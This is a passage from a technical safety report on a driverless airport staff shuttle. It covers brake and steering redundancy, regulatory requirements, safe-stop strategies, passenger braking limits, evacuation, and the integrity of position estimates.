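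### Brake and steering recalls

Recalls of electric and hybrid cars show how electronic brakes and steering fail in service. These cars have a driver and are not fully drive-by-wire, but their software, controllers and motors are similar to those in a shuttle.

On 29 October 2026, General Motors recalled 67,380 electric vehicles because a software defect could make them briefly lose braking. Daily Voice's *Dangerous Defects Force Huge Recall Of GM Vehicles* (2026) reports that this can happen when a driver brakes lightly in a sharp, slow turn while going over a bump or dip. The recall includes the Cadillac Lyriq, which also had a brake-software recall in 2024. General Motors explained that the 2024 defect could make the anti-lock system activate wrongly below 25 mph and keep releasing the brake pressure, with no warning signs. An airport shuttle makes slow turns over uneven joints all day,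 and a back-up brake controller running the same defective software as the main one would also release the brakes.

In 2025, Volvo recalled 11,469 cars because of a brake defect introduced by an over-the-air update meant to fix rear-view cameras. NHTSA warned that some plug-in hybrids and electric cars could lose their brakes completely after coasting downhill for 1 minute 40 seconds in certain modes. A supplier therefore can't skip retesting the brakes just because an update is meant for another part of the vehicle.

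Hardware can have shared weaknesses too. Tesla recalled 376,241 cars over a loss of power-steering assistance, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026). Claims Journal (2025) reported that excess voltage could overstress the parts that drive the steering motor. On a shuttle, the same excess voltage could destroy both steering channels if they share a power supply.

Volvo Trucks recalled vehicles in August 2025 because a steering-guidance feature could malfunction and cause a loss of control. The remedy was to disable the feature (CarComplaintData, 2025), which is possible when a driver can steer without it. The operator of a drive-by-wire shuttle would have to take the vehicle out of service until the supplier had a repair.

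### Evidence that the back-up works

An assessor should expect several kinds of evidence, since each can miss problems that another finds.

Before designing back-ups, engineers analyse how the vehicle could fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the parts and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. A fault tree starts with an event such as "no steering" and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If a fault tree for the shuttle shows that one blown fuse is enough to cause "no steering", that fuse is a single point of failure.

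An independence analysis is used to find connections between the two channels that wiring diagrams leave out. Someone has to inspect a finished shuttle, because a diagram may show two cables but not that an installer tied them together beside a hot motor. The analysis should also cover design tools, suppliers, software updates and the technicians who service both channels.

In fault injection, engineers cause faults deliberately. On the shuttle they would cut the power to motor A, freeze its controller, send it false angle readings and drive it hard to one side. They would run these tests at full speed, with a full load, on the slipperiest surface within the operational design domain. In each test they should record how long control takes to return and how far the front corner moves, and the slowest result matters more than the average. They should repeat the tests with one battery nearly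 flat, since a back-up motor may perform well only when its battery is well charged. Fault injection shows how the shuttle responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur.

Start-up self-tests check for hidden faults once the shuttle is in service. Before the shuttle leaves, it should turn its wheels slightly with motor A alone and then with motor B alone, because a test that uses both motors together can pass even when one has failed. It should also apply each brake separately.

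Singapore's airside rules would allow this mistake. *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025), from the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore, calls for daily checks that the braking and steering systems work, but does not specify a separate check of each channel. It lists maintenance activities, including those for the drive-by-wire chassis, power and signal connections, the takeover function and the switch to a minimal risk manoeuvre, but leaves the frequency of periodic maintenance to the manufacturer or developer. If the back-up steering were tested only every 30 days, hidden faults would last 180 operating hours on average, and the rate of losing both channels this way would rise to 1.8 in 100 million per hour, above the ASIL D limit. The airport should ask for daily tests of each channel.

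### What the standards and UN rules require

None of the three main voluntary standards dictates how many channels a vehicle must have.

| Standard | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis of common causes; at ASIL D, protection against at least 99% of single-point hardware faults and 90% of hidden ones | The architecture and the fault-tolerant time |
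| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers fault detection, degraded operation and the independence of back-ups | The architecture and any acceptable failure rate |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance on designing and validating the whole automated driving system, including its response to faults | The number of channels and the switch-over time |

ISO 26262 weights its hardware percentages by how often each fault occurs, and they do not cover software errors. The standard lets a developer split an ASIL D requirement between two channels with lower grades, but only if the channels are sufficiently independent.

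Three UN regulations contain more specific rules, though they don't bind a shuttle that stays on a closed apron. Regulation 13 covers brakes on buses and heavier goods vehicles, Regulation 13-H covers brakes on cars and light goods vehicles, and Regulation 79 covers steering. A 14-seat shuttle would come under Regulation 13, which requires a secondary brake that can stop the vehicle if the main one fails. At 20 km/h, the regulation's formulas for buses give maximum stopping distances of about 6.1 m with the main brake and 9.2 m with the secondary one. The shuttle's sensors must detect obstacles far enough ahead to allow for the longer distance.

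Regulation 79 also covers steering and brakes that share an energy supply. A 2015 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs reaffirmed that steering has priority if that supply fails. On a shuttle with one battery, this could leave too little power for electric brakes, which is another reason to fit a spring-applied brake.

Regulators have revised the steering rules repeatedly since 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* reports that WP.29, the UN's vehicle forum, that year adopted a clarification for full-power systems such as steer-by-wire. It also reports that the 2025 changes accidentally altered approval requirements, so the car industry's association proposed transitional rules.

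A larger revision, the 05 series, is meant to allow approval of automated vehicles with no manual controls (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025)). The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists it among the proposals for the June 2026 vote. If adopted as proposed, the 05 series would allow countries to stop accepting any approvals to older versions from 1 September 2029. A buyer who may later want to use the shuttle on public roads should therefore ask which series its steering approval follows.

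In May 2026 the UN's expert group approved a further change that matters for steer-by-wire. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), it clarifies that steering must still meet the performance requirements for an intact system if the control transmission fails, so the steering would have to be fail-operational for that kind of fault. The performance tests take place on a level surface with good grip, normally between 0 and 45 °C, so passing them would not show that the shuttle can switch motors on a wet slope with a full load.

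In January 2026 the same group approved an amendment that lets automated vehicles demonstrate braking performance under Regulation 13 through the safety-case provisions of Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The June proposals also included supplements to Regulations 13 and 13-H.

Car makers and parts suppliers have proposed adding software identification to all three regulations. Manufacturers would have to tell the approval authority's testers which hardware and software affect performance, GlobalAutoRegs reports. An airport can already write a similar duty into its contract by requiring the supplier to report every change to the vehicle's software and repeat the steering and brake fault-injection tests before the shuttle carries staff again.

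## Stopping safely with workers and equipment on board

A damaged shuttle with working back-ups can stop in several ways, some of which can hurt people. Fallback is the vehicle's response when it cannot continue its trip safely. It is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The UN rules call this a "mitigated risk condition".

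### Choosing a stop by what still works

A vehicle reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the aim is the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest. The vehicle may break a traffic rule during the manoeuvre, for instance by stopping in a live lane. Once the manoeuvre starts, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal driving by itself.

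The standard sets minimum requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. It leaves out the decision to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the triggers. It is also meant for light-duty vehicles, which may exclude a loaded 14-seat bus. The supplier therefore has to write most of the selection rules. For the illustrative shuttle, they might look like this:

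| What has happened | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One of two overlapping cameras fails | Steering, brakes and enough vision for low speed | Finish the trip at 10 km/h, then leave service |
| One steering motor fails | The other motor, brakes, sensors | Pull into a permitted place within 30 seconds' drive; if there is none, stop in lane |
| The main computer fails | The simple back-up computer, steering, brakes | Stop in lane along the stored path |
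| Both steering motors fail | Brakes | Brake in a straight line at once |
| Someone steps in front | Everything | Emergency braking |
| The shuttle has hit something, or may have | Possibly everything | Stay put until a person has looked underneath |

The 30 seconds matches the stopping time in the earlier steering calculation. The shuttle needs to stop quickly because whatever broke the first motor may soon affect the second. At 10 km/h, the shuttle covers about 83 m in 30 seconds.

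If the second motor fails while the shuttle is pulling over, the shuttle has to switch to a straight stop. Collision avoidance keeps running throughout the manoeuvre, so a worker who walks in front of the shuttle still triggers emergency braking.

### Cruise's second stop

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

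The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them. The car ended the manoeuvre early because of an abnormal wheel-speed reading, not because it recognised a person. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

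Pulling over is usually a good rule because a car standing in traffic can cause a second crash. It failed here because it depended on the car correctly identifying what it had just hit, which is hard. Moving by mistake may kill somebody, which is far worse than blocking a service road for several minutes by waiting needlessly. The shuttle should therefore stay where it is after any suspected contact, even if its sensors detect a clear road.

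The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted the year before the collision, would not clearly have prevented this. It requires the ADS, after an accident, to aim to stop and then to aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. On a literal reading of that requirement, the Cruise car did both. The regulation's general duty to protect human life is a reason not to perform the manoeuvre in such a case, but a supplier should write that exception into its own rules.

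A person can also cause a collision by overriding a safe stop. In August 2025, a driverless bus at Hong Kong's airport stopped for an obstruction, but a duty officer mistakenly instructed it to continue and it hit a parked tow tractor, according to Mok's *Driverless shuttle bus hits tow tractor in second Hong Kong airport collision*.

### Places where the shuttle must not stop

The aircraft crossing in the hazard analysis is 40 m wide and the shuttle is 6 m long, so the shuttle must travel 46 m to clear it, which takes about eight seconds at full speed. If the main computer fails halfway across, an ordinary in-lane stop would leave fourteen people in the path of an aircraft. The stored emergency path must therefore end beyond the crossing.

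A failed drive motor is harder to handle. On level ground, where rolling resistance slows the shuttle by about 0.15 m/s², it could coast for roughly 100 m from full speed. On a 2% upward slope it would coast only about 45 m, leaving its tail on the crossing. The spring brake, which clamps when power fails, could also stop the shuttle on the crossing. A small reserve battery could keep the brake released for ten seconds, but it adds a part that might release the brake at the wrong moment. Neither coasting nor the battery guarantees that the shuttle will clear the crossing, so a stop there must trigger an immediate alarm to the apron controller, who can hold the aircraft.

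Jet blast makes a stopping place dangerous only at certain times. A lay-by behind an empty stand is fine until an aircraft parks there and starts its engines. The shuttle needs current information about the stand before it chooses the lay-by, and if it breaks down there, the control centre has to arrange for the engine start to be delayed. Opening the doors could increase the danger, since the cabin protects passengers from the blast.

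If the shuttle stops across a fire route, the problem is how long it stays there. Under international aviation rules, airport fire crews should reach any point on an operational runway within three minutes, and a recovery truck may take longer than that to arrive. As a partial remedy, EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows an operator to ask the ADS of a stopped shuttle to move it to a better place nearby, using whatever still works, at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, moving 46 m takes about 28 seconds.

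Firefighters may also need to move the shuttle themselves. A proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists "move out of way" among the instructions that an ADS must have a strategy for. The manufacturer could use remote intervention or let the official drive. The shuttle has no steering wheel, so the official would need a plug-in hand controller. The EU rules allow one, again at up to 6 km/h, if the person using it stays within 10 m and in sight of the vehicle.

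### Hard braking and the people inside

If the shuttle travels at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

A vehicle moving at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) travels 2.8 m during a half-second delay before braking. Gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² adds 10.3 m, for a total of about 13 m. Hard braking at 5 m/s² adds 3.1 m, for a total of about 6 m.

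If a worker steps out 8 m ahead of the shuttle, hard braking stops it about 2 m short of them. If it brakes gently, it hits the worker at 14 km/h, but anyone standing inside probably stays upright. Under Regulation 2022/1426, protecting people outside the vehicle must not come second to protecting people inside. The shuttle therefore has to brake hard, and the airport has to protect the riders before the shuttle sets off.

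In the early 1930s C. F. Hirshfeld, working for the American streetcar industry, tested standing people on a moving platform to find out when they lost their balance. On average, they lost it at an acceleration of about 1.6 m/s² with no support, 2.3 m/s² with an overhead strap and 2.6 m/s² with a vertical pole. Many people lost their balance at lower accelerations, and a worker carrying a tool case in each hand has no free hand for a strap or pole.

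Where no specific traffic rule applies, the EU limits acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving for a vehicle meant to carry standing or unrestrained people. This is higher than the average levels at which Hirshfeld found that people lost balance with no support or with an overhead strap, but slightly lower than the average for a pole. The acceleration also may not change faster than 5 m/s³, which gives people time to shift their feet. At that rate, braking takes about half a second to build up to 2.4 m/s², which adds 1.3 m to the stopping distance. The vehicle may exceed both limits in an emergency. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, it should aim for no more than 4.0 m/s² unless the failure is severe, but even 4.0 m/s² is well above Hirshfeld's average for people holding a strap.

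The 2.4 m/s² limit also applies to braking and cornering combined. On a bend with a 20 m radius, the shuttle at 20 km/h has a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², which leaves about 1.8 m/s² for braking. Its stopping distance rises from 9.2 m on a straight to 11.2 m on the bend, so the bend may need a lower speed limit.

Seated riders can tolerate harder braking, but how much harder depends on the seat. A smooth seat with a friction coefficient of 0.3 holds a relaxed person in place up to a deceleration of about 3 m/s². Above that, they need to brace with their legs, which someone looking at a phone may not do in time. A seat belt removes most of this uncertainty.

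| Riders | Braking the design relies on | Stopping distance from 20 km/h | Highest speed for a 6 m stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some standing | 1.5 m/s² | 13.1 m | 13 km/h |
| All seated, no belts | 2.4 m/s² | 9.2 m | 15 km/h |
| All seated and belted | 5 m/s² | 5.9 m | 20 km/h |

The distances leave out the time braking takes to build up, so real stopping distances would be longer. The last column shows how letting workers stand lengthens the trip. At 13 km/h, the 2 km trip takes just over nine minutes instead of six.

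A hard stop on an ordinary bus can injure several people without any collision. In Macau, six passengers suffered injuries including bruises to the cheek and thigh when their driver braked sharply after a car reportedly cut in, according to Macau Daily Times' *Six injured in bus accident*. The Standard (2026) reported that six people suffered minor injuries on the apron at Hong Kong's airport on 29 July 2026, when their bus stopped suddenly and was believed to have swerved.

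Nobody has publicly established whether a human was driving the Hong Kong bus. It probably had a driver, because it was taking passengers between the gates and an aircraft, whereas the airport's known driverless buses carry staff. The stop is therefore evidence of how braking affects people on an apron bus, but not of how well driverless vehicles brake. In *At least 5 injured in crash between bus and luggage trailer*, Ma (2026) reported a separate crash earlier that month, in which a manually operated luggage trailer hit a passenger bus and injured five people.

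A 14-seat shuttle on a six-minute route should have seat belts and not allow standing. The main argument against belts is that workers who board several times a day may not wear them. If a belt comes undone or someone stands up during the trip, the shuttle should slow to 13 km/h and play an announcement rather than stop hard immediately, which could cause the kind of fall that belts are meant to prevent.

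### Tool cases, trailers and balance

Braking affects loose equipment in the same way as loose passengers. A 20 kg tool case on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 does not slide when the vehicle brakes at 2.4 m/s². At 5 m/s² it slides about 2.2 m if nothing is in the way, and after the first metre it is moving at 2 m/s relative to the cabin, roughly at shin height. A case on wheels starts rolling under much gentler braking.

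The European load-restraint standard EN 12195-1 assumes a forward force of 0.8 times the load's weight for road transport. The straps on a 50 kg generator must therefore resist about 390 N, which is well above the force from the shuttle's hardest planned stop. A collision could produce far larger forces, so heavy items belong in a separate compartment behind a bulkhead. A latch sensor can confirm that the compartment is shut, but not that the straps are tight. A trained loader has to check the straps, or the compartment needs fixed slots that only accept a properly seated case.

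Trailers can lengthen a vehicle's stopping distance. Suppose a 3-tonne baggage tractor pulls 6 tonnes of unbraked dollies on a wet surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The tractor alone could brake at 4.9 m/s² and stop from 20 km/h in about 6 m. With the dollies, its tyres have to slow three times the mass, so its deceleration drops to 1.6 m/s² and the stopping distance doubles to about 12 m. The dollies may also push the tractor sideways in a bend. If the tractor doesn't measure its towed load, its control software has to plan for the heaviest permitted train. The illustrative shuttle tows nothing, and its safety case would need new braking tests before anyone added an equipment trailer.

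A load's position matters as well as its weight. If workers put 300 kg of equipment 1 m behind the rear axle of a shuttle with a 3 m wheelbase, they take 100 kg off the front axle, and the front tyres have less grip for steering. Hard braking shifts weight forward again, just as the ADS may be steering towards the kerb. Axle-load sensors can detect the imbalance before departure, but not a crate that slides during the stop. Braking tests should include the worst permitted load position as well as the heaviest load.

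### Doors, illness and fire

The shuttle has no driver to check the cabin before departure, so it needs interlocks that stop it from moving until the doors are locked, every occupied seat has a fastened belt and the equipment compartment is shut. Each check can give a wrong result. For example, a worker can buckle the belt behind their back, and a toolbag on a seat can register as a passenger. Cabin cameras detect some of these cases.

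Hong Kong's conditions for the driverless buses on its Airportcity Link cover doors and passenger monitoring but don't mention seat belts. According to the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Trial and Pilot Use of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs)* (2026), a bus must not move unless its door is securely closed. When a remote operator is in charge, an unsecured door must also set off a sound and visual alarm in the control centre, and the operator must be able to see the passengers on camera.

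Passengers also need a way to stop the vehicle. The EU regulation requires a control that requests a minimal risk manoeuvre, unlike the red button on a factory machine, which stops the machine at once. This matters on the aircraft crossing, where the shuttle should finish crossing before stopping. The cabin control should light up and play a message such as "stopping after the crossing", or a frightened passenger will keep pressing it. An outside button can act immediately, because the people who can reach it are standing next to the shuttle.

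If the design relies on a remote operator, the EU regulation also requires an audiovisual intercom, cameras inside and outside, and a way for the operator to open powered doors. An air-conditioning failure on an apron bus at Shanghai's Pudong airport on 2 August 2026 shows what the operator would need to do with this equipment. *上海浦东机场一接驳车空调故障致旅客不适，春秋航空致歉* (2026) includes Spring Airlines' timeline of the failure, which happened while the bus was waiting to unload. Passengers complained of the heat at 01:35:48. The driver announced the fault about a minute later, then tried restarting the system and reported the fault to the duty office. The doors opened at 01:40:28, with the cabin at 29.4 °C.

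The airline said the abnormal heat lasted about five minutes, while a passenger described forty minutes without air conditioning and people knocking on the windows. A driverless shuttle that loses its main power also loses its cooling, possibly in direct sun, so it needs a cabin thermometer, an intercom with its own battery and a time limit after which someone must get the passengers out.

When a passenger falls ill, the remote operator should usually send the shuttle to the nearest stop where medics can meet it, rather than stop it at once. The whole route takes six minutes, and an ambulance can reach a staff stop more easily than a random stretch of service road. On the way, the operator should talk another passenger through first aid.

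Evacuation depends on where the shuttle has stopped. On 11 July 2026, the driver of a bus to Seoul's Incheon airport lost consciousness on the motorway, and passengers steered and braked the bus to a halt on the emergency lane. It stopped so close to the roadside planting that its door would not open normally. The passengers used the emergency release to force a gap, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *大巴司机晕倒了！* (2026). A shuttle that pulls over too close to a wall could also trap its riders. The Airportcity Link buses have one double door on the near side and eight emergency windows, four of them on the far side. Each of the shuttle's permitted stopping places should leave room for the door to open.

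Battery fires leave the least time to evacuate. UN Regulation 100, on the safety of electric vehicles, requires a warning at least five minutes before a spreading battery fault endangers the cabin. If the shuttle needs up to a minute to reach a permitted stop, and fourteen people leave through one door at two seconds each, everyone is out within a minute and a half. An injured passenger or a jammed door could use up much of the remaining time, so the door needs a mechanical release that works without power. Because there is no driver to lead people away from moving aircraft, the airport should practise the evacuation with its staff, including at night, so that they know which way to walk.

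### How far the rules go

The EU regulation is the most specific of the five main documents, as it sets braking limits and requires certain cabin equipment. UN Regulation 185 leaves more to the manufacturer. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the examples given range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

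The regulation's weak point is where the vehicle stops. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 paper from SAE, the engineering body behind the J3016 levels, pointed out that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location" or require manufacturers to report that a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in one. In July, the drafting group removed text about the chosen stop location from its guidance on reporting. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group will return in the next phase to stops whose location may have contributed to a collision. In September, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it.

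Another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), is that vehicles leaving their operational design domain should aim for a safe place where stopping complies with traffic rules. This is hard to reconcile with ISO 23793-1, which accepts that the safest stop may break those rules. On an apron, the site operator can resolve the conflict by providing for the shuttle's emergency stops in the site's driving rules.

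The voluntary standards add little guidance on where a vehicle should stop. ISO 22737 requires a low-speed vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and developers can use ISO 23793-1 to define the manoeuvre for reaching it. ISO 3691-4 requires emergency-stop controls and brakes that apply when power fails, which suits a factory floor, where standing still is nearly always safe. UL 4600 calls for a safety case arguing that the vehicle's fallback behaviour is acceptably safe, including for its occupants, but sets no braking limit.

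A shuttle could therefore stop across a fire route every week without its manufacturer having to report the location under Regulation 185. The airport's contract should require a report of every stop outside a permitted place, with the cause, the braking rate, how long the shuttle stood there and whether anyone on board fell.

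## Proving that the vehicle knows its position to within decimetres

To stay in its lane, the shuttle has to estimate its position accurately and detect when that estimate is no longer reliable. It has 0.70 m to spare on each side, and steering and mapping errors use up more than half of that. The safety case has to show that the position error stays within the remainder, or that the shuttle stops in time when the error might exceed it.

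### Why average accuracy proves little

Suppliers usually quote accuracy, the typical size of the position error, often as the value that 95% of errors stay below. Suppose the shuttle's error is 5 cm for 99.9% of the time and 2 m for the rest. The average error is about 5 cm, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But the error would be 2 m for 43 seconds of a 12-hour day, and a shuttle 2 m to one side of its path is well outside its lane.

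*A Review of System Integration and Current Integrity Monitoring Methods for Positioning* (Hassan, El-Mowafy and Wang) lists three requirements besides accuracy. Integrity means that the system gives a timely warning when its position estimate may be dangerously wrong. Continuity means that it works throughout a trip without unplanned interruptions. Availability is the share of time when the estimate is good enough to use.

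*AMISS* (2026), a study of aircraft that navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, links integrity to a low rate of missed alarms and continuity to a low rate of false ones. Improving one often worsens the other. A very sensitive monitor misses few faults, but if it raises one false alarm every 100 hours, a fleet of 200 shuttles each running 12 hours a day makes 24 needless stops daily.

### Comparing the error with two limits

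In service, the shuttle can't measure its true position error, because it would need a more accurate position to compare with. Instead it continually estimates an upper bound on the error, called the protection level. It compares this with the alert limit, the largest safe error, which the designers set in advance. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), a study from the car maker Ford, distinguishes four outcomes.

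| Comparison | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Error < protection level < alert limit | Normal operation | The shuttle drives on safely |
| Protection level < error < alert limit | Misleading information | The bound is wrong, but the shuttle is still within its margin |
| Protection level < alert limit < error | Hazardously misleading information | The shuttle drives on and may leave its lane |
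| Alert limit < protection level | Position unavailable | The shuttle must stop, even if the true error is small |

Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning, which is called hazardously misleading information. Engineers should also investigate harmless cases of misleading information, because the same fault could cause a larger error next time.

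### Where the shuttle's 0.30 m comes from

Suppose the steering can leave the shuttle up to 0.20 m off its intended path, and the map can place the lane edge up to 0.20 m from its true position. The alert limit is what remains:

0.70 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.30 m

A real supplier would have to replace both 0.20 m figures with measured ones.

The calculation subtracts both errors in full because a map error doesn't vary from trip to trip. If a surveyor recorded a kerb 0.20 m out of place, every shuttle has that error there on every trip until someone corrects the map. *AMISS* also notes that map errors are generally correlated from one place to the next. Engineers often combine independent random errors by their squares, because such errors rarely reach their limits together. That method would leave √(0.70² − 0.20² − 0.20²) = 0.64 m here, but it would wrongly treat the map error as random.

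The target integrity risk is 1 in 100 million per hour, the same rate the steering must meet. If position errors followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, only 1 in 100 million would be larger than 5.73 standard deviations. To keep the rest within 0.30 m, the standard deviation could be at most 0.30 / 5.73 = 0.052 m, and 95% of errors would then be below 1.96 × 0.052 ≈ 0.10 m.

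Reid and colleagues reach almost the same figures for cars on US local streets. The position error must stay within a limit of 0.29 m, and within 0.10 m 95% of the time. For freeways, the figures are 0.57 m and 0.20 m. They start from the goal of making roads a hundred times safer and derive a maximum rate of one dangerous positioning failure per 100 million hours.

The agreement on local streets is partly a coincidence. Reid's team assumed narrower lanes with tight bends and allowed for heading error, but subtracted nothing for steering or map errors. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the error budget equally between the map and live positioning. Its limit for keeping a car in a freeway lane is 0.41 m, but it allows a failure rate a hundred times higher because a driver is watching.

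Aviation and rail meet similar failure rates while allowing much larger position errors. According to Reid and colleagues, the alert limit is 5 m for the most demanding instrument landings and 2.5 m for telling which of two parallel tracks a train is on. Experience from these industries is therefore stronger evidence for the method than for the 0.30 m limit.

### Why the Gaussian step fails

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real position errors may not be Gaussian. Suppose the shuttle's errors have the required standard deviation of 0.052 m for 99.99% of the time, but 0.50 m for the remaining 0.01%, perhaps beside one hangar. The chance that the error exceeds 0.30 m at a given moment is then about 5.5 in 100,000, which is 5,500 times the figure in the Gaussian calculation. The accuracy at 95% is still 0.10 m, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

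The calculation also treats a rate per hour as a probability per position estimate. If each error lasts about a minute, an hour contains 60 separate chances to fail. For Gaussian errors, correcting this only tightens the required accuracy from 0.10 m to about 0.09 m. But the shuttle could leave the lane each time it passes the bad patch beside the hangar.

### Heading error and bends

If the shuttle's heading estimate is wrong, its nose and tail can be off to opposite sides even when its centre is in the right place. Leaving out a small term for height and roll, Reid and colleagues calculate the total sideways bound as

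sideways error + (error along the lane + half the vehicle's length) × heading error in radians

As a rule of thumb, they replace the bracketed term with the vehicle's full length. For the 6 m shuttle, a heading error of 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians) then uses up 0.05 m.

A bend with a 20 m radius reduces the clearance on each side by about another 0.10 m, because the middle of the shuttle's straight body cuts towards the inside of the lane while its corners swing out.

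| Place | Side clearance | Alert limit after steering and map errors | Left for position after a 0.5° heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 3.5 m lane | 0.70 m | 0.30 m | 0.25 m |
| Bend of 20 m radius, 3.5 m lane | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 0.15 m |
| Straight aircraft crossing, lane widened to 4.5 m | 1.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.75 m |

Widening the lane by 0.20 m on the bend would restore the lost clearance and is probably much cheaper than better positioning. Reid and colleagues suggest that a detailed map could also store the positioning requirement for each place, so the vehicle applies a strict limit only where needed.

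### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts the times to distances and calculates its own position and clock error. Without corrections, the position is usually accurate to a few metres. A reference station at a known position can measure the errors it shares with the shuttle, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, and send corrections. The most precise method, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), also counts the wavelengths of the satellite's radio signal, each about 19 cm long. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How Precise GNSS Unlocks Scalable, Cost-Effective Mapping for ADAS and Autonomy* says correction networks provide centimetre-level accuracy, using one supplier's service as its example.

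That accuracy depends on a clear view of the sky. Beside a terminal, a signal may reach the shuttle only after bouncing off the glass, and the longer path makes the satellite seem further away. If the reflection makes the receiver miscount wavelengths, the position can be several decimetres wrong while its reported uncertainty is only a few centimetres.

Interference can also be deliberate. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, which makes the loss obvious. Spoofing replaces them with false signals that produce a plausible but wrong position. The US *State-of-Technology Review* lists radio interference among the main challenges for driverless vehicles at airports. *Analysis of GNSS Interference Events Based on TRITON GNSS-R Measurements* (2025) reports serious concern about the recent extent of interference in air and sea transport.

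### Lidar map matching

The shuttle can find its position without a satellite signal by matching lidar scans to a stored map. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (2026) describes a method that uses two maps. One divides space into 0.8 m cubes and stores the average position and spread of the laser points in each, which captures shapes such as walls and poles. The other divides the ground into 0.125 m squares and stores how strongly each reflects the laser, which captures painted lines. The software predicts the vehicle's position, tries many positions around the prediction and chooses the one where the current scan fits the maps best.

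When a vehicle locates itself by matching camera images to a map, one candidate match always fits best, even if all of them fit badly. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026), which applies this method to runways and taxiways, argues that a trustworthy system must recognise when no candidate fits well. It also points out that a painted line fixes a vehicle's sideways position but not its position along the line, whereas a painted number fixes both.

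A bare apron has few walls or poles to match against the map. A long fence, like a painted line, shows how far the vehicle is to one side of it but not how far along it the vehicle is. The surroundings also change, as when an airliner parks where the map has open space or resurfacing removes the painted lines.

*LP-LIL* (2026) uses three checks to detect when the map is no longer useful for finding the vehicle's position. It measures what share of the scan lies near mapped points, counts the usable matches and calculates how firmly they fix the position in its weakest direction. Beside a long fence, a scan could pass the first two checks and fail the third, because sliding along the fence barely changes the fit. If the problem persists, the system stops using the map and tracks the vehicle's movement against recent scans. The checks may miss an error if someone moves a mapped row of containers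 by half a metre, because the scan could still match the map firmly but in the wrong place.

Smoke can make lidar fail gradually or suddenly, and thick fog or de-icing spray might do the same. In one test in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), lidar data kept arriving but got steadily worse. In another, the updates stopped. The system switched to radar in both cases. It treated lidar data as stale after 1.5 seconds, during which the shuttle would travel about 8 m at full speed.

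Lidar is also open to attack. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser returns caused three popular lidar positioning methods to err by at least 4.2 m, which is more than the width of the shuttle's lane.

Even without an attacker, it is hard to calculate a reliable protection level from a scan match. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) explains that combining sensors requires an accurate model of each sensor's errors, which is hard to obtain for matching methods. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* calls rigorous risk calculation for these methods "an unsolved and cumbersome problem". It matches individual landmarks instead, for which there is an equation for integrity risk. An airport could help by installing reflective posts at surveyed positions along the route.

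### Inertial sensing, wheel odometry and shared causes

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and wheel odometry measures distance by counting wheel turns. Together they let the shuttle track its movement from its last known position between satellite and lidar updates, which typically arrive 10 to 20 times a second. Autonomous Vehicle International describes satellite positioning and inertial sensors as complementary, because satellite positions correct the drift of the inertial sensors, and the inertial sensors cover short losses of satellite signal.

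Neither method observes anything outside the vehicle, so their errors accumulate. If a tyre with a 300 mm radius wears down by 3 mm, the shuttle overestimates the distance it has travelled by 1%. Wheels can also slip on wet paint. A heading error of 0.57 degrees moves the shuttle sideways by 1% of the distance it drives.

Positioning methods that look independent often depend on one another. The highway system uses satellite positions to build its lidar maps, so a satellite error during the survey could end up in the map. *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) notes that most camera-based methods for places with poor satellite reception still start from a satellite position.

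The shared clock is an easily overlooked source of position error. If a fault shifts the timestamps on sensor data by 50 milliseconds, the shuttle's estimated position is wrong by 28 cm along the lane at full speed, and its estimated heading on the 20 m bend is wrong by 0.8 degrees.

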